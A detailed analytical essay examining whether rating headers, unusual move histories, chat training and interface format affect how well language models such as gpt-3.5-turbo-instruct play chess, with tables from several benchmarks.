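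Agreement measures how often the model predicts the move a human played, not how strong its moves are. If a beginner hangs a queen and the model predicts it, the score goes up. A header that made the model play better could therefore lower its agreement with weak players. To test strength, an engine would have to calculate how much each move the model chose under each header worsened the model's position. Siu and Istead did not need to do this because their aim was to predict human moves.

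The positions from players rated 900 to 1,100 are still the closest thing to a low-rating test. The model saw the same positions under two headers, one with ratings of around 1,000 and the other with ratings of 2900 and 2800. If it took its level mainly from the header, it should have avoided the players' mistakes under the grandmaster header and so matched far fewer of their moves, but its match rate was only 0.8 percentage points lower than under the other header.

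The model already agreed often with these players under the grandmaster header. It matched 45.3 percent of their moves, the same share as a Maia network chosen to match the players as closely as possible. Maia networks are neural networks trained on games by human players in a narrow band of ratings. Lc0, a very strong chess network that is not trained to imitate people, matched only about 34 percent. These figures are consistent with two explanations. The model may have inferred from the moves already in the record how weak the players were, so that the header no longer mattered. Alternatively, a model playing at about 1,750 may naturally have more in common with players rated 1,000 than a superhuman engine does.

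If the ratings were responsible for the improvement, it should be largest where the grandmaster header most overstates the players' strength. The gain was 0.8 points for players rated around 1,000, 0.9 points for the broad Lichess selection and 0.1 points for over-the-board games. The small gain for over-the-board games fits skill inference if those players were strong, because a grandmaster header would then be closer to the truth. The result for players rated around 1,000 fits less well, because they were the furthest from grandmaster level but their gain was slightly smaller than that for the broad Lichess selection.

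Siu and Istead changed the names, ratings and time control together, which leaves other explanations open. People play differently with three minutes than with two hours, and a time control such as 180+0 also suggests an online game. Either clue could help the model predict moves on Lichess without inferring anything about skill. Siu and Istead also added 500 points to each over-the-board rating to allow for the difference between FIDE and Lichess ratings, so the headers made some players look much stronger than they were.

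The two prompts with a description are a better comparison, because they used the same kind of description with different headers. Replacing the grandmaster header with the original one changed the results by at most 0.1 points in any column, including the one for players rated around 1,000. This suggests that the names and ratings of two world champions have little effect when the prompt also describes the actual game. But many of the descriptions mention the players' ratings, which may have made the header redundant.

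A header should matter most in the opening. In the rapid games, the advantage of the real ratings was 1.2 points over all moves and 1.0 points without the opening. In the blitz games, it was 1.0 and 0.9. The smaller advantage without the opening fits skill inference, but Carlsen and Kasparov have favourite openings that differ from those of a typical blitz player. A model that followed their preferences could lose agreement in the opening without playing any better or worse.

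### Where the belief in the header came from

The claim that a strong player's header greatly improves the model's chess seems to have spread without a comparison to support it. Slatton's thread includes only games played with his grandmaster header. The note on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* rates the model's play "when prompted correctly", but does not compare correct and incorrect prompts. Siu and Istead similarly describe the model as strong when prompted appropriately, and cite Carlini's observation that newer GPT models often make illegal moves.

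All of these statements could be true even if the ratings had no effect, because anyone who switched from a chat prompt to Slatton's prompt changed the model, the format, the names and the ratings at the same time, and saw a very large improvement.

There are no public matches in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was given a list of moves without a header, or a header that describes weak players. The first kind of match is needed to measure how much the header helps in total, and the second to tell whether the model uses the ratings in it.

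### An experiment that would settle the question

Six headers would be enough to separate the effects of format, strength and identity. The player names would be question marks except in headers that test the effect of names, and the result tag would contain an asterisk, the PGN code for an unfinished game.

| Header | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| None | The value of having a header at all |
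| Standard tags, no names or ratings | The effect of the format |
| The same, with both ratings at 1200 | The effect of low ratings |
| The same, with both ratings at 1900 | Ratings close to the model's own level |
| The same, with both ratings at 2800 | The effect of high ratings |
| Carlsen and Kasparov, no ratings | The effect of famous names |

The header with ratings of 1900 is included because the training data may not cover ratings as low as 1200. Willison quotes a minimum rating of 1800 for GPT-4's training games. If the same minimum applied to this model, its training data would cover ratings of 1900 and 2800, and a difference in play between those two headers would support skill inference even if the 1200 header had no effect.

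The opponent should be Stockfish at a single level close to the model's strength, with a fixed amount of search per move instead of a time limit. The model would play each opening once as White and once as Black under every header. The experimenter would need to count "1-0" as a resignation when the model outputs it as Black, and decide in advance how to score illegal moves.

An experimenter needs about 190 games with each of two headers, against an equal opponent, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 100-point rating difference between them at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 50-point difference requires about 760 games with each header. At 760 games each, six headers would need about 4,600 games, or 9,200 if the experimenter tested them at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Acher spent $100 on 878 games, including some by the more expensive GPT-4, so 9,200 games would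 have cost about $1,000 at 2023 prices.

A second test could find smaller effects with less computation. The experimenter would take several thousand positions from real games, give the model the same preceding moves under each header, and use Stockfish to measure how much worse the model's move was than the best one. Because the positions are the same under every header, differences in difficulty cancel out. Unlike in a full game, the model's earlier mistakes can't affect its later moves. Comparing positions from early and late in the games would show whether the header's influence fades as moves accumulate. At temperature 0, the test would need many positions where players rated 1,200 and 2,400 usually choose different moves.

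Because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has been retired, an outside researcher would probably have to run both tests on an open model that completes text and plays reasonable chess. If the developer has published the training data, the researcher can check how many games by weak players the data contains and whether the records of those games include ratings, which would make a null result much easier to interpret than Acher's. The result still would not show how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct itself responded to a header, because models trained on different collections of games may respond differently to the same rating tag.

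## Changing the moves or the opponent instead of the header

If a model infers the players' skill from context, bad moves in the record should weaken its play regardless of the ratings in the header. In September 2023, Carlini and Acher each gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct game records full of strange moves. Carlini found that the model solved far fewer puzzles. Acher found that it still beat a very weak opponent and rarely made illegal moves, but his tests could not have detected a moderate loss of strength.

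### The same position with a different past

Many different sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position. An ordinary engine uses little more than the placement of the pieces, so the sequence hardly affects its play. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has to work out the position from the moves, which also give it evidence about the players. Carlini compared how well it solved positions when given the moves from the real game and when given a different, absurd sequence that led to the same board.

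Carlini generated the absurd sequences with a program called proofgame, which he doesn't identify further. A proof game is a list of moves from the starting position to a given one, which proves that the position is legally reachable, according to *fast chess proof algorithm, not shortest*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. The chess utility texelutil has a command of the same name, which the GitHub thread *Exit proofgame after it finds a list of moves leading to a position* describes as optimised for random positions.

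Such a program only has to get the right pieces onto the right squares. Its moves don't have to be sensible, and it has to get rid of every piece missing from the target position along the way. In Carlini's example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, then gives the knight away too. Carlini checked that the generated sequences led to the intended positions.

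With the absurd histories, the model was "only half as good" at solving the positions. Carlini doesn't state how many positions he used. The Elo formula can roughly convert the effect into rating points, because Lichess rates puzzles by how often people solve them. If a player's success rate on puzzles of a certain difficulty falls from 60 to 30 percent, their puzzle rating has dropped by about 220 points, and a fall from 80 to 40 percent is a drop of about 310. Puzzle ratings and game ratings are different scales, but these drops are about as large as, or larger than, the 223 points the model lost in Acher's games at the higher temperature.

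### Weak players or a lost board

Carlini offers two explanations, that the model inferred that the players were weak or that it lost track of the board. His experiment can't distinguish between them because the absurd move histories are both very bad chess and very unusual text. An experimenter would have to vary these two properties independently.

| Moves leading to the puzzle | If the model infers weak players | If the model loses track of the board |
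|---|---|---|
| A real game between strong players | Strong play | Strong play |
| Sound moves in a very unusual order | Strong play | Weaker play |
| A real game between beginners | Weaker play | Strong play |
| A generated proof game | Weaker play | Weaker play |

Carlini compared real games with proof games, but both explanations predict the same result for that comparison. He could have tested them better by comparing equally difficult puzzles from weak and strong players' games, because all the histories would then have been ordinary human chess. His data allowed this, since each puzzle came from a Lichess game and Lichess records the players' ratings.

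Knowing the types of errors would also have helped. Carlini's test counted both illegal moves and legal but wrong moves as failures, and he doesn't report how many there were of each. A large rise in illegal moves would have suggested that the model had lost track of the board. Finding no such rise would have been less informative, since a model that has misplaced a single piece can miss a tactic and still output a legal move.

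There are some reasons to favour the lost-board explanation. Beginners lose queens by oversight, but they don't usually spend several moves promoting a pawn to a knight just to give the knight away. The proof games therefore resemble beginners' games only in that both are badly played. They probably resemble almost nothing in the training data, while the real histories are ordinary chess games, some of which the model may even have seen in training.

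The size of the drop also fits poorly with skill inference if OpenAI filtered this model's chess games as it did GPT-4's. The weakest players in such data are about as strong as the model, so imitating them shouldn't halve its success on puzzles. But the model may have seen weaker games elsewhere in its training text.

### A joke opening under a grandmaster header

Carlini's Bongcloud prompt kept his usual grandmaster header but included a very bad move, 2. Ke2. The model replied 2... Ke7, which shows that high ratings don't force it to play good moves. The reply is poor evidence that the model treated the players as weak, because, as Carlini guessed, people who face this joke opening usually aren't in a serious game and so copy it.

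The header may have made the bad move more likely. It names Carlsen and gives the result as a draw, which matches the well-known drawn game in which Carlsen and Nakamura both brought out their kings. If that game was in the training data, Ke7 was a natural way to continue the record. Carlini doesn't report what the model did after move two, so it isn't clear whether it would have kept playing badly.

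### Opponents and openings that make no sense

Acher tested the model with strange moves in two other ways. In 61 games, its opponent played random legal moves. In another 73, both sides' first ten moves were random, and the model then played on against Stockfish. The table compares these with the 439 ordinary games in *Debunking the Chessboard*. Its last column counts only moves that were impossible on the board, leaving out resignations, unfinished promotions and comments.

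| Opponent and opening | Games | Games ended by an illegal output | Games ended by an impossible move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, normal opening | 439 | 70 | 6 |
| Random mover, normal opening | 61 | 16 | 0 |
| Stockfish, ten random first moves | 73 | 2 | 2 |

Against the random mover, the model won 44 of the 45 games in which it produced no illegal output, and drew the other by repetition. In 13 of the remaining 16 games, it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, for example writing hxg8= instead of hxg8=Q. In the other three, it began a comment instead of a move. The model clearly didn't sink to its weak opponent's level, since the two sides would then have won about equally often.

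A smaller drop would not have shown up, because almost anyone who knows the rules can beat an opponent that moves at random. GPT-4, which Acher rated nearly 400 points lower, scored 58.5 out of 59 against the same opponent, excluding games with illegal moves. The stronger model could therefore have lost several hundred rating points and still won nearly every game.

The games were also short, averaging 14.4 moves compared with 50 in the ordinary games. The shortest lasted two moves because the random mover allowed the fastest possible checkmate. The opponent often gives away a piece within the first few moves, after which even mediocre play wins. An engine could measure the quality of the model's moves in these games, but Acher reports only the results and the illegal outputs.

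For the same reason, the zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. In the ordinary games, the model made about one impossible move in every 3,800. Even at ten times that rate, 61 games of this length would contain only about two impossible moves.

The random openings are a better test of whether the model loses track of the board. A claim had circulated on X that GPT models played badly after random first moves. Its author later deleted the post, and Acher writes that the original experiment was neither conclusive nor reproducible. In his own games with random openings, the model made an impossible move in 2 of 73 (3 percent), compared with 1.4 percent of ordinary games. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few games, the true rate after random openings could be as high as about 10 percent.

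These results make it less likely that every strange sequence of moves breaks the model's representation of the board, but a broken representation could still explain the results on Carlini's puzzles. Ten random moves at the start of a game leave many pieces on or near their original squares, while the moves in a proof game may be absurd throughout. A model with a slightly wrong representation of the board can also keep playing legal moves, yet it may fail a puzzle that requires one exact solution.

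The random openings don't test skill inference either, because it predicts weak moves rather than illegal ones. Acher gave no rating for these games because the random moves soon left one side with a clear advantage. He could have avoided this by keeping only the openings that Stockfish evaluated as balanced. Karvonen later used random starting positions to study playing strength in small chess models whose internals he could inspect.

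### Two players, two levels of skill

Carlini described his result as a possible sign that the model adapts to the skill of its *opponent*. But a proof game supplies the earlier moves of both sides, so the side the model takes over has also been giving pieces away. In Acher's games against a random mover, the model chose its own side's earlier moves, which were mostly sensible, so only the opponent had played badly.

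The two results are compatible if the model estimates each player's skill separately. It could learn to do this from game records, because PGN headers have separate rating tags for White and Black, and databases contain some games between unequal players. The opponent's blunders would still be indirect evidence of the skill of the model's side, but the model's own moves and rating tag would count for more.

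Extending the simplified Bayesian example shows this. Suppose that half of all players are strong and half weak, and that nine games in ten pair two players of the same kind. If the opponent is obviously weak, the probability that the model's side is strong falls to 10 percent. A header that multiplies the odds by 19 raises it to 68 percent, and five sound moves by the model's side raise it to about 85 percent.

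On these numbers, a model that infers skill could still play well against a random mover if the header gives its side a high rating, as Acher's did. Without the header, it would take 11 sound moves for the probability to return to even, and by then many of the games would be nearly over. Removing the header would therefore make the random-opponent test more demanding. The opponent would also need to be stronger than a random mover, while still blundering often, for a drop in the model's strength to affect the results.

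Acher's games are evidence against a simple version of skill inference, in which the model estimates one skill level for the whole game and the opponent's blunders sharply lower that estimate. They don't rule out a version in which the model estimates each player's level separately. Testing this second version would require game records in which one side plays badly and the other plays well, with the model taking over the weaker side in some games and the stronger side in others.

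### Bugs in the prompts of code models

Programming is a close parallel, because a language model that completes a program also has to continue whatever the earlier author wrote. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, a model trained on public code, wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

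Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with good ones, so good context brought out ability that the model didn't show by default. People claimed the grandmaster header did the same. The paper suggests labelling training code by quality and then prompting with the "high quality" label, which is a direct counterpart of a rating tag.

The Codex researchers faced the same problem as Carlini, since buggy examples might simply have confused the model. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor because they had chosen bugs that are common in real code, such as loops that run one step too far or single-character typos. Programs with these bugs often run normally but give wrong answers, and the training data contained plenty of them. The same argument doesn't apply to Carlini's proof games. The chess equivalent of the buggy code would be a game record with the ordinary mistakes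 of club players.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, classifies the Codex result as unwanted imitation. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor reproduces that pattern more faithfully. The larger models still wrote more correct code than the smaller ones, even after buggy prompts, but the gap between their performance with clean and buggy prompts was wider.

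Codex is several generations old, and later studies used newer models. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) had seven models complete code at places where programmers had made real mistakes. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code in these places, and did much better on normal code. This doesn't isolate the effect of context, because those places may also be harder to get right.

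Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, controlled for difficulty by keeping the task the same and changing only the surrounding code. They tested five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that explore a project's files and write the missing part. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, they made similar code elsewhere in the project either secure or insecure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent.

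Three of the models then reviewed their own insecure solutions and identified the flaw 70 percent of the time on average. They could often recognise mistakes they had made, much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict the Stockfish move that punished its own blunder. Warning the models not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five but didn't close it.

These results could mean that the models copied a specific pattern, or that they inferred a careless programmer and wrote careless code in general. Only the second would be comparable to inferring a player's skill in chess. Sun and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 96 tasks, in which the models had to add a new web application to a project that already contained others. Flaws in the existing applications made the new one less secure when the same kind of flaw could occur in it. Unrelated kinds of flaws had only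 small and inconsistent effects, which suggests that the models mostly copied patterns.

The Bongcloud reply fits this copying well, because the model repeated the move it had just seen. But in Carlini's puzzles, a queen thrown away ten moves earlier gives the model no pattern to copy when solving the current position. Even if copying is the main way that bad context harms current models, it doesn't explain the drop on those puzzles.

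The result for unrelated flaws is less decisive than the large effects in the C and C++ tasks. Even relevant flaws lowered the share of correct and secure web applications by only 3.4 points on average when the prompt gave no advice about existing code. The researchers tested unrelated flaws with an instruction to follow the project's style. That instruction increased the effect of relevant flaws, up to 9 points for one model. Each model made 288 attempts per condition, too few to reliably detect a general decline of two or three points.

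## Completion models against chat models

In the 2023 tests, changing the model affected play far more than changing the header did. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher found no difference between two grandmaster headers, but he rated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct almost 400 points above GPT-4, a chat model. He concluded that chat training makes a model worse at chess. He may well be right, but GPT-4 also received a different prompt through a different interface, and OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models' training data compare.

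### Four OpenAI models against Stockfish

Acher tested two completion models and two chat models. The table counts every output that wasn't a legal move as illegal, including resignations.

| Model | Interface | Games against Stockfish | Games ended by an illegal output | Rating, counting those games as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696 |
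| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | None, as it lost the other two |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | None, as it lost the other one |

The 16 and 32 percent figures understate the difference between the two best models. Most of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's illegal outputs were resignations, and it made an impossible move only about once in 3,800 moves. GPT-4 never resigned, and almost all its illegal outputs were impossible moves, which it made about once in 160 moves. Its games averaged 48 moves, so that rate would end about one game in four.

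Illegal moves explain only part of GPT-4's low rating of 1305. In the 64 games where it made no illegal move, it scored 4.5 points, for a rating of 1371. Even if it had won the other 30 games, its rating would have been about 1700, roughly the same as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's. So it must also have chosen weaker moves, unless it was winning nearly every game that it lost by an illegal move. The 1305 rating has a standard error of about 85 points because GPT-4 scored so little.

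Acher also prompted the two kinds of model differently. When he gave the chat models his grandmaster headers, they tended to write explanations, or moves that his program couldn't read. He replaced the headers with a system message telling the model that it was a top international grandmaster playing a serious game, and sent each move as a separate message. In the example he prints, both sides' moves are user messages, so the model's own earlier moves would have appeared to come from the user.

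Some of GPT-4's failures seem to result from this arrangement. Against an opponent that moved at random, it produced an illegal output in 26 of 85 games, and in 8 of those it wrote only a move number, such as "12...", with no move. However, Acher's program automatically completed pawn promotions for GPT-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He writes that GPT-4 would otherwise have made illegal moves much more often.

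The system message described the player's strength as plainly as a rating header does, but GPT-4 still played at a rating of about 1,300. This is consistent with skill inference if no prompt could have made GPT-4 play better, but it shows that describing the player as a grandmaster isn't enough to produce strong chess.

The older completion model, text-davinci-003, is the most useful comparison because it had similar training to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the same kind of prompt. It made an illegal move in nearly every game, including all 21 against the random mover, and none of its games lasted more than 20 moves. The illegal moves were in correct notation but impossible on the board. A completion interface and a good header are not enough for strong play, so the two models must have differed in something else, such as their size or the chess games they trained on.

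### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared 13 language models from several companies by having each play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model received the same query, which told it to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT models, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

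The other companies' base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions or chat, also played badly. This surprised Rauno, who had assumed after the 2023 reports that base models were now generally decent at chess (*Rauno's Shortform*). The gap between base and chat versions was much smaller for these companies' models than for OpenAI's.

No model lost a game for making an illegal move. According to a Dynomight passage quoted by a reader under the Hackaday article, the program restricted the open models to legal moves. OpenAI's interface didn't allow this, so its models got up to ten tries at a legal move, and if all ten failed, the program chose one at random. The results therefore mostly reflect move quality, although an OpenAI model that often failed ten times would have been playing partly at random.

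Games against a very weak opponent can show which models play reasonable chess, but not how strong those models are. The prompt is a more serious problem. A commenter on Rauno's post pointed out that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, while researchers normally give a base model a text to continue. Blocking illegal moves doesn't solve this, because the model may still assign poor probabilities to the legal ones. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

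Instruction training can't be the main reason for the results, although Hackaday concluded from them that models trained on instructions do better at tasks phrased as instructions. Chat models also learn to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 was trained in the same style as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but could hardly finish a game.

Rauno lists four explanations that Dynomight proposed: instruction tuning destroys a skill that large base models have; gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on more chess; some transformer designs suit chess better; and different types of training data compete. The models differ in too many ways for the results to test the last two. Readers of the post suggested two more, that the chat interface makes models play worse and that OpenAI had secretly connected a chess engine.

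The main comparisons each change several things at once.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4 | The engine | Model, chat training, interface and prompt | GPT-4 plays much worse |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo | The engine, and perhaps the pretrained model | Later training, interface and prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo rarely finishes a game |
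| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-003 | Interface, header and style of later training | Model, and probably its training data | text-davinci-003 rarely finishes a game |
| Base and chat versions of an open model | Pretraining and instructions | Later training | Both play badly |

### Damage from chat training

GPT-4 is the best evidence that chess skill can be damaged after pretraining. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games rated 1,800 or higher, yet the model played far below that level. If it learned to predict those games well, something after pretraining must have weakened the skill or made it hard to use.

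Testing whether chat training damages chess play requires two versions of one pretrained model, with and without chat training, both continuing the same raw game record. Acher's study has no such pair. The similar names of gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggest a common origin, but don't establish that they share a pretrained model. Acher considered differences in prompt and training data before concluding that chat training seemed to be the main reason for the chat model's weaker play.

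The open models in Dynomight's test do come in comparable base and chat versions, but the base versions played so badly that chat training had little skill to damage. So chat training isn't the main reason the chat versions were poor at chess, at least under an instruction prompt. The results are weak evidence of how chat training affected GPT-4, which had probably learned much more chess.

Chat models also differ greatly from one another. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested a range of models on the same 1,000 puzzles.

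| Chat model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |

GPT-4o solved more than twice as many puzzles as GPT-4, although both had chat training and used a chat interface, so chat training doesn't reduce every model to the same low level. The puzzle project converts GPT-4o's score to an Elo of 1790. This is close to the usual estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that estimate comes from full games, and a model can solve half of a set of puzzles and still lose most games by blundering in other positions.

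### The chat interface

A chat model receives a game record inside a message, and the natural continuation of a message is an answer. In a forum discussion of *Something weird is happening with LLMs and Chess*, one reader argued that users therefore can't give the model exactly the text they want, because the system always wraps it in other text. In Acher's early trials, chat models responded to a PGN header with explanations, which fits this account.

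LLM Chess, the benchmark in which language models play against a random mover, also provides evidence that format matters. Its original version gave the model no record of the game. On each turn, the model could get a diagram of the board, get the list of legal moves, or make a move. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin reports that the ordinary chat models of 2024 won no games in this setting. Many games were drawn at the 200-move limit.

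One of those models was GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the GPT-4 that beat Acher's random mover in almost every game without illegal moves. The versions and rules differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But GPT-4 Turbo is unlikely to have had so much less chess skill than GPT-4, and the puzzle results suggest that it had slightly more. The missing game record is a more likely reason for its weaker results. Models that learned chess from lists of moves may be unable to use much of what they learned when given only a diagram.

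The chat interface can't explain every failure, because text-davinci-003 failed without one. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of chat training, which teaches a model to treat its input as a message to answer. If the chess skill survives chat training, a better prompt should bring it back. Dynomight later got much stronger play from GPT-4o by changing the prompt, which suggests that chat training had hidden at least some of the skill without erasing it.

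### Differences in training data

If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on many more chess games than other models were, that would explain why text-davinci-003 and other companies' base models played badly. A few of the model's stray outputs also fit this explanation. In three of Acher's games, it began a comment with the tag that chess sites add to stored games to record how much time a player has left. Another comment began "(Leko-G", probably the start of a reference to a game by the grandmaster Peter Leko. The model was evidently trained on annotated PGN records, though the comments aren't enough to tell how many.

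A commenter on Rauno's post estimated, without giving a basis, that chess makes up perhaps 1 to 4 percent of the documents in OpenAI's training data, and a smaller share of the text because game records are short. In the discussion of *Something weird is happening with LLMs and Chess*, another reader guessed that someone at OpenAI had prepared the games so that the model learned to predict only the winner's moves. A model trained that way would not need a header to aim for a win, but nothing OpenAI has published supports this guess.

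Data alone can't explain GPT-4's weak play, since its training data included filtered games. It may have had fewer of them than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it was also a newer and generally more capable model. The explanation that fits the most results is that a model needs both enough chess games in its pretraining and a way to use what it learned. On this account, text-davinci-003 and the open models probably lacked the games, while the chat training and format made it harder for GPT-4 to use what it had learned. This is still an inference, because the models' training is mostly secret.

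### A hidden chess engine

In a forum thread on *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, some readers suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wasn't playing the games itself. One suggested that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning, added a special case for it to the model, and left it out of later models when the publicity faded. Another thought that the model detected chess games and passed them to an engine.

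The model's errors are the best evidence that a chess engine isn't choosing its moves. Across the ordinary games and those with random openings, Acher found eight impossible moves. In three, the model moved a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king to capture. In three others, a piece jumped over one blocking its path. Of the remaining two, one was a pawn capturing a pawn of its own colour, and the other was a move to a square the piece couldn't reach. A chess engine generates its moves from the rules, so it doesn't make such mistakes.

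The model also played worse at a higher temperature and solved fewer puzzles when Carlini gave it absurd move histories, neither of which affects a chess engine. A chess player who reviewed some of its wins noticed that it missed several forced checkmates, which even a modest engine usually finds quickly.

Ordinary text prediction is enough to explain all these flaws, including the unfinished comments about grandmaster games. OpenAI could in principle have built a deliberately weakened engine that reproduces them, but there is no reason to think it did.

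### Chess ratings of later models

General chat models have improved a lot since these comparisons, mainly through reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, *LLM Chess* found a clear separation between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Once the better models began to beat the random mover, the project added the chess engine Komodo Dragon as an opponent. The engine has Chess.com ratings at various skill levels, which allowed the project to estimate the models' ratings on that site's scale. Saplin wrote that by September 2025 GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player.

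In August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle held a chess exhibition for language models in its Game Arena. Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won, but still describes language models in general as bad at chess. *Deep Research Report* (2026), a compilation of chess results, says that eight models took part and each had up to four tries per move. It also cites Carlsen's estimate of about 1,200 for o3, and a rating of 758 on LLM Chess for o3 at its low reasoning setting. A model can therefore win a tournament among language models and still have a beginner's rating against an engine.

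The compilation, from March 2026, still lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the best general-purpose language model, with a rating of about 1,800. A more recent ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, places several newer models above that. It estimates strength from games against other language models and against engines with known Lichess ratings.

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Lichess rating | 95% range | Estimated FIDE rating | Legal at first attempt |
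|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 2132 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 18 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 2040 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 6 | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 1987 | 100% |

By these estimates, the best chat models are now two or three hundred points stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was. But the samples are tiny, and the ranges extend low enough to include a rating close to Acher's 1,750. The FIDE figures are even less certain, since they come from a survey of people who play in both systems.

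Models in the ranking also get much more help than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. Each receives a code for the current position, a drawing of the board, the full list of moves, the opponent's last move and its own earlier reasoning. After an illegal move, it gets a warning and one more try. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had to reconstruct the position from the moves and choose its next one without any intermediate steps.

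*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a third benchmark's July results written by the language model Claude, reportedly puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a rating of only 1149. That is more than 1,000 points below the same model's Lichess rating, a gap over twice as large as the one Acher found between his best completion model and GPT-4. The two ratings can't both describe the model's strength on a common scale. *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing even Chess.com and FIDE ratings. The benchmarks also differ in their prompts, reasoning settings and rules for illegal moves.

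The summary of *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) concludes that language models are barely at the level of a novice and attributes this to a failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time without help and 73 percent when the prompt included a list of them. But a model can copy a move from a list without tracking the board, so the 27 percent failure rate with the list must have another cause, such as ignoring the list or answering in the wrong format. The same cause could explain some of the failures without the list.

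The stronger recent results show that chat-trained models can play good chess if they can reason before moving. They don't show whether chat training harmed GPT-4's ability to predict a good move directly, because a reasoning model can compare several moves in writing and correct a poor first guess. The benchmarks also don't vary the players' stated ratings, so high scores on them aren't evidence about the effect of a rating header.

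## Recovering stronger play from chat models

If chat training hides a model's chess skill without erasing it, a better prompt or a little further training should bring the skill back. Several people have tried this on OpenAI's chat models since 2023, and most got better play. The largest gains came from changing how they presented the game to the model. One study compared the same prompt with and without a stated rating, and the rating made very little difference.

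### Sending the whole record before every move

In an ordinary chat game, each side sends only its latest move. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes another method, which originally came from an online comment. After a fixed opening prompt, the user sends the full record of the game so far in every message. The author tried both methods with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and estimated that, with the full record, it played at about 1,000 Elo and made only legal moves for the first 20 to 30 turns.

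| Opponent, with the author's estimate of its rating | Full record in every message | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The author, playing a bizarre opening | ChatGPT won on move 19 | No legal move by move 8 |
| Stockfish level 1 (850) | ChatGPT won on move 22 | No legal move by move 14 |
| Stockfish level 2 (950) | Illegal move on move 33, when far ahead | Not played |
| Stockfish level 3 (1,050) | Illegal move on move 20, with material even | Not played |

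The author played only these six games with this model, so the figure of 1,000 is little more than a guess. If illegal moves count as losses, ChatGPT scored one point out of three against Stockfish opponents with an average rating of 950. That corresponds to a rating of about 830, with a standard error of more than 200 points. The opponents' ratings are also doubtful, because Slatton put Stockfish level 4 on Lichess at 1,700, and neighbouring levels are unlikely to be 650 points apart.

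The contrast between the two columns is better evidence, because the model failed much earlier in the ordinary conversations. Those conversations still contained every earlier move, spread over the previous messages, so the full record only presented the same information about the game in a different form.

The author suggests two reasons why this might help. A complete record looks more like the game records in the training data, which don't alternate between two speakers. The repeated moves also give the model more text to process before it answers, and so more opportunity to work out the position. Running out of context space doesn't explain the later failures, since a full record takes only about 100 tokens and the author got the same failures after starting a new conversation with the whole record.

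GPT-4 needed the method much less. In an ordinary conversation it checkmated the author in 24 moves, although it didn't recognise that the game was over. Given the full record, it beat Stockfish level 1 in 25 moves, but against level 3 it began writing moves for both sides at move 29.

Replacing the list of moves with a description of the board did not fix GPT-3.5's play. The author tried Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code for where the pieces stand. The model had trouble keeping the code correct from the start, and it made its first illegal move on move 7. It had probably seen far more lists of moves than FEN codes in training, even though a person can work out the position more easily from FEN.

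### Telling the model that it is a grandmaster

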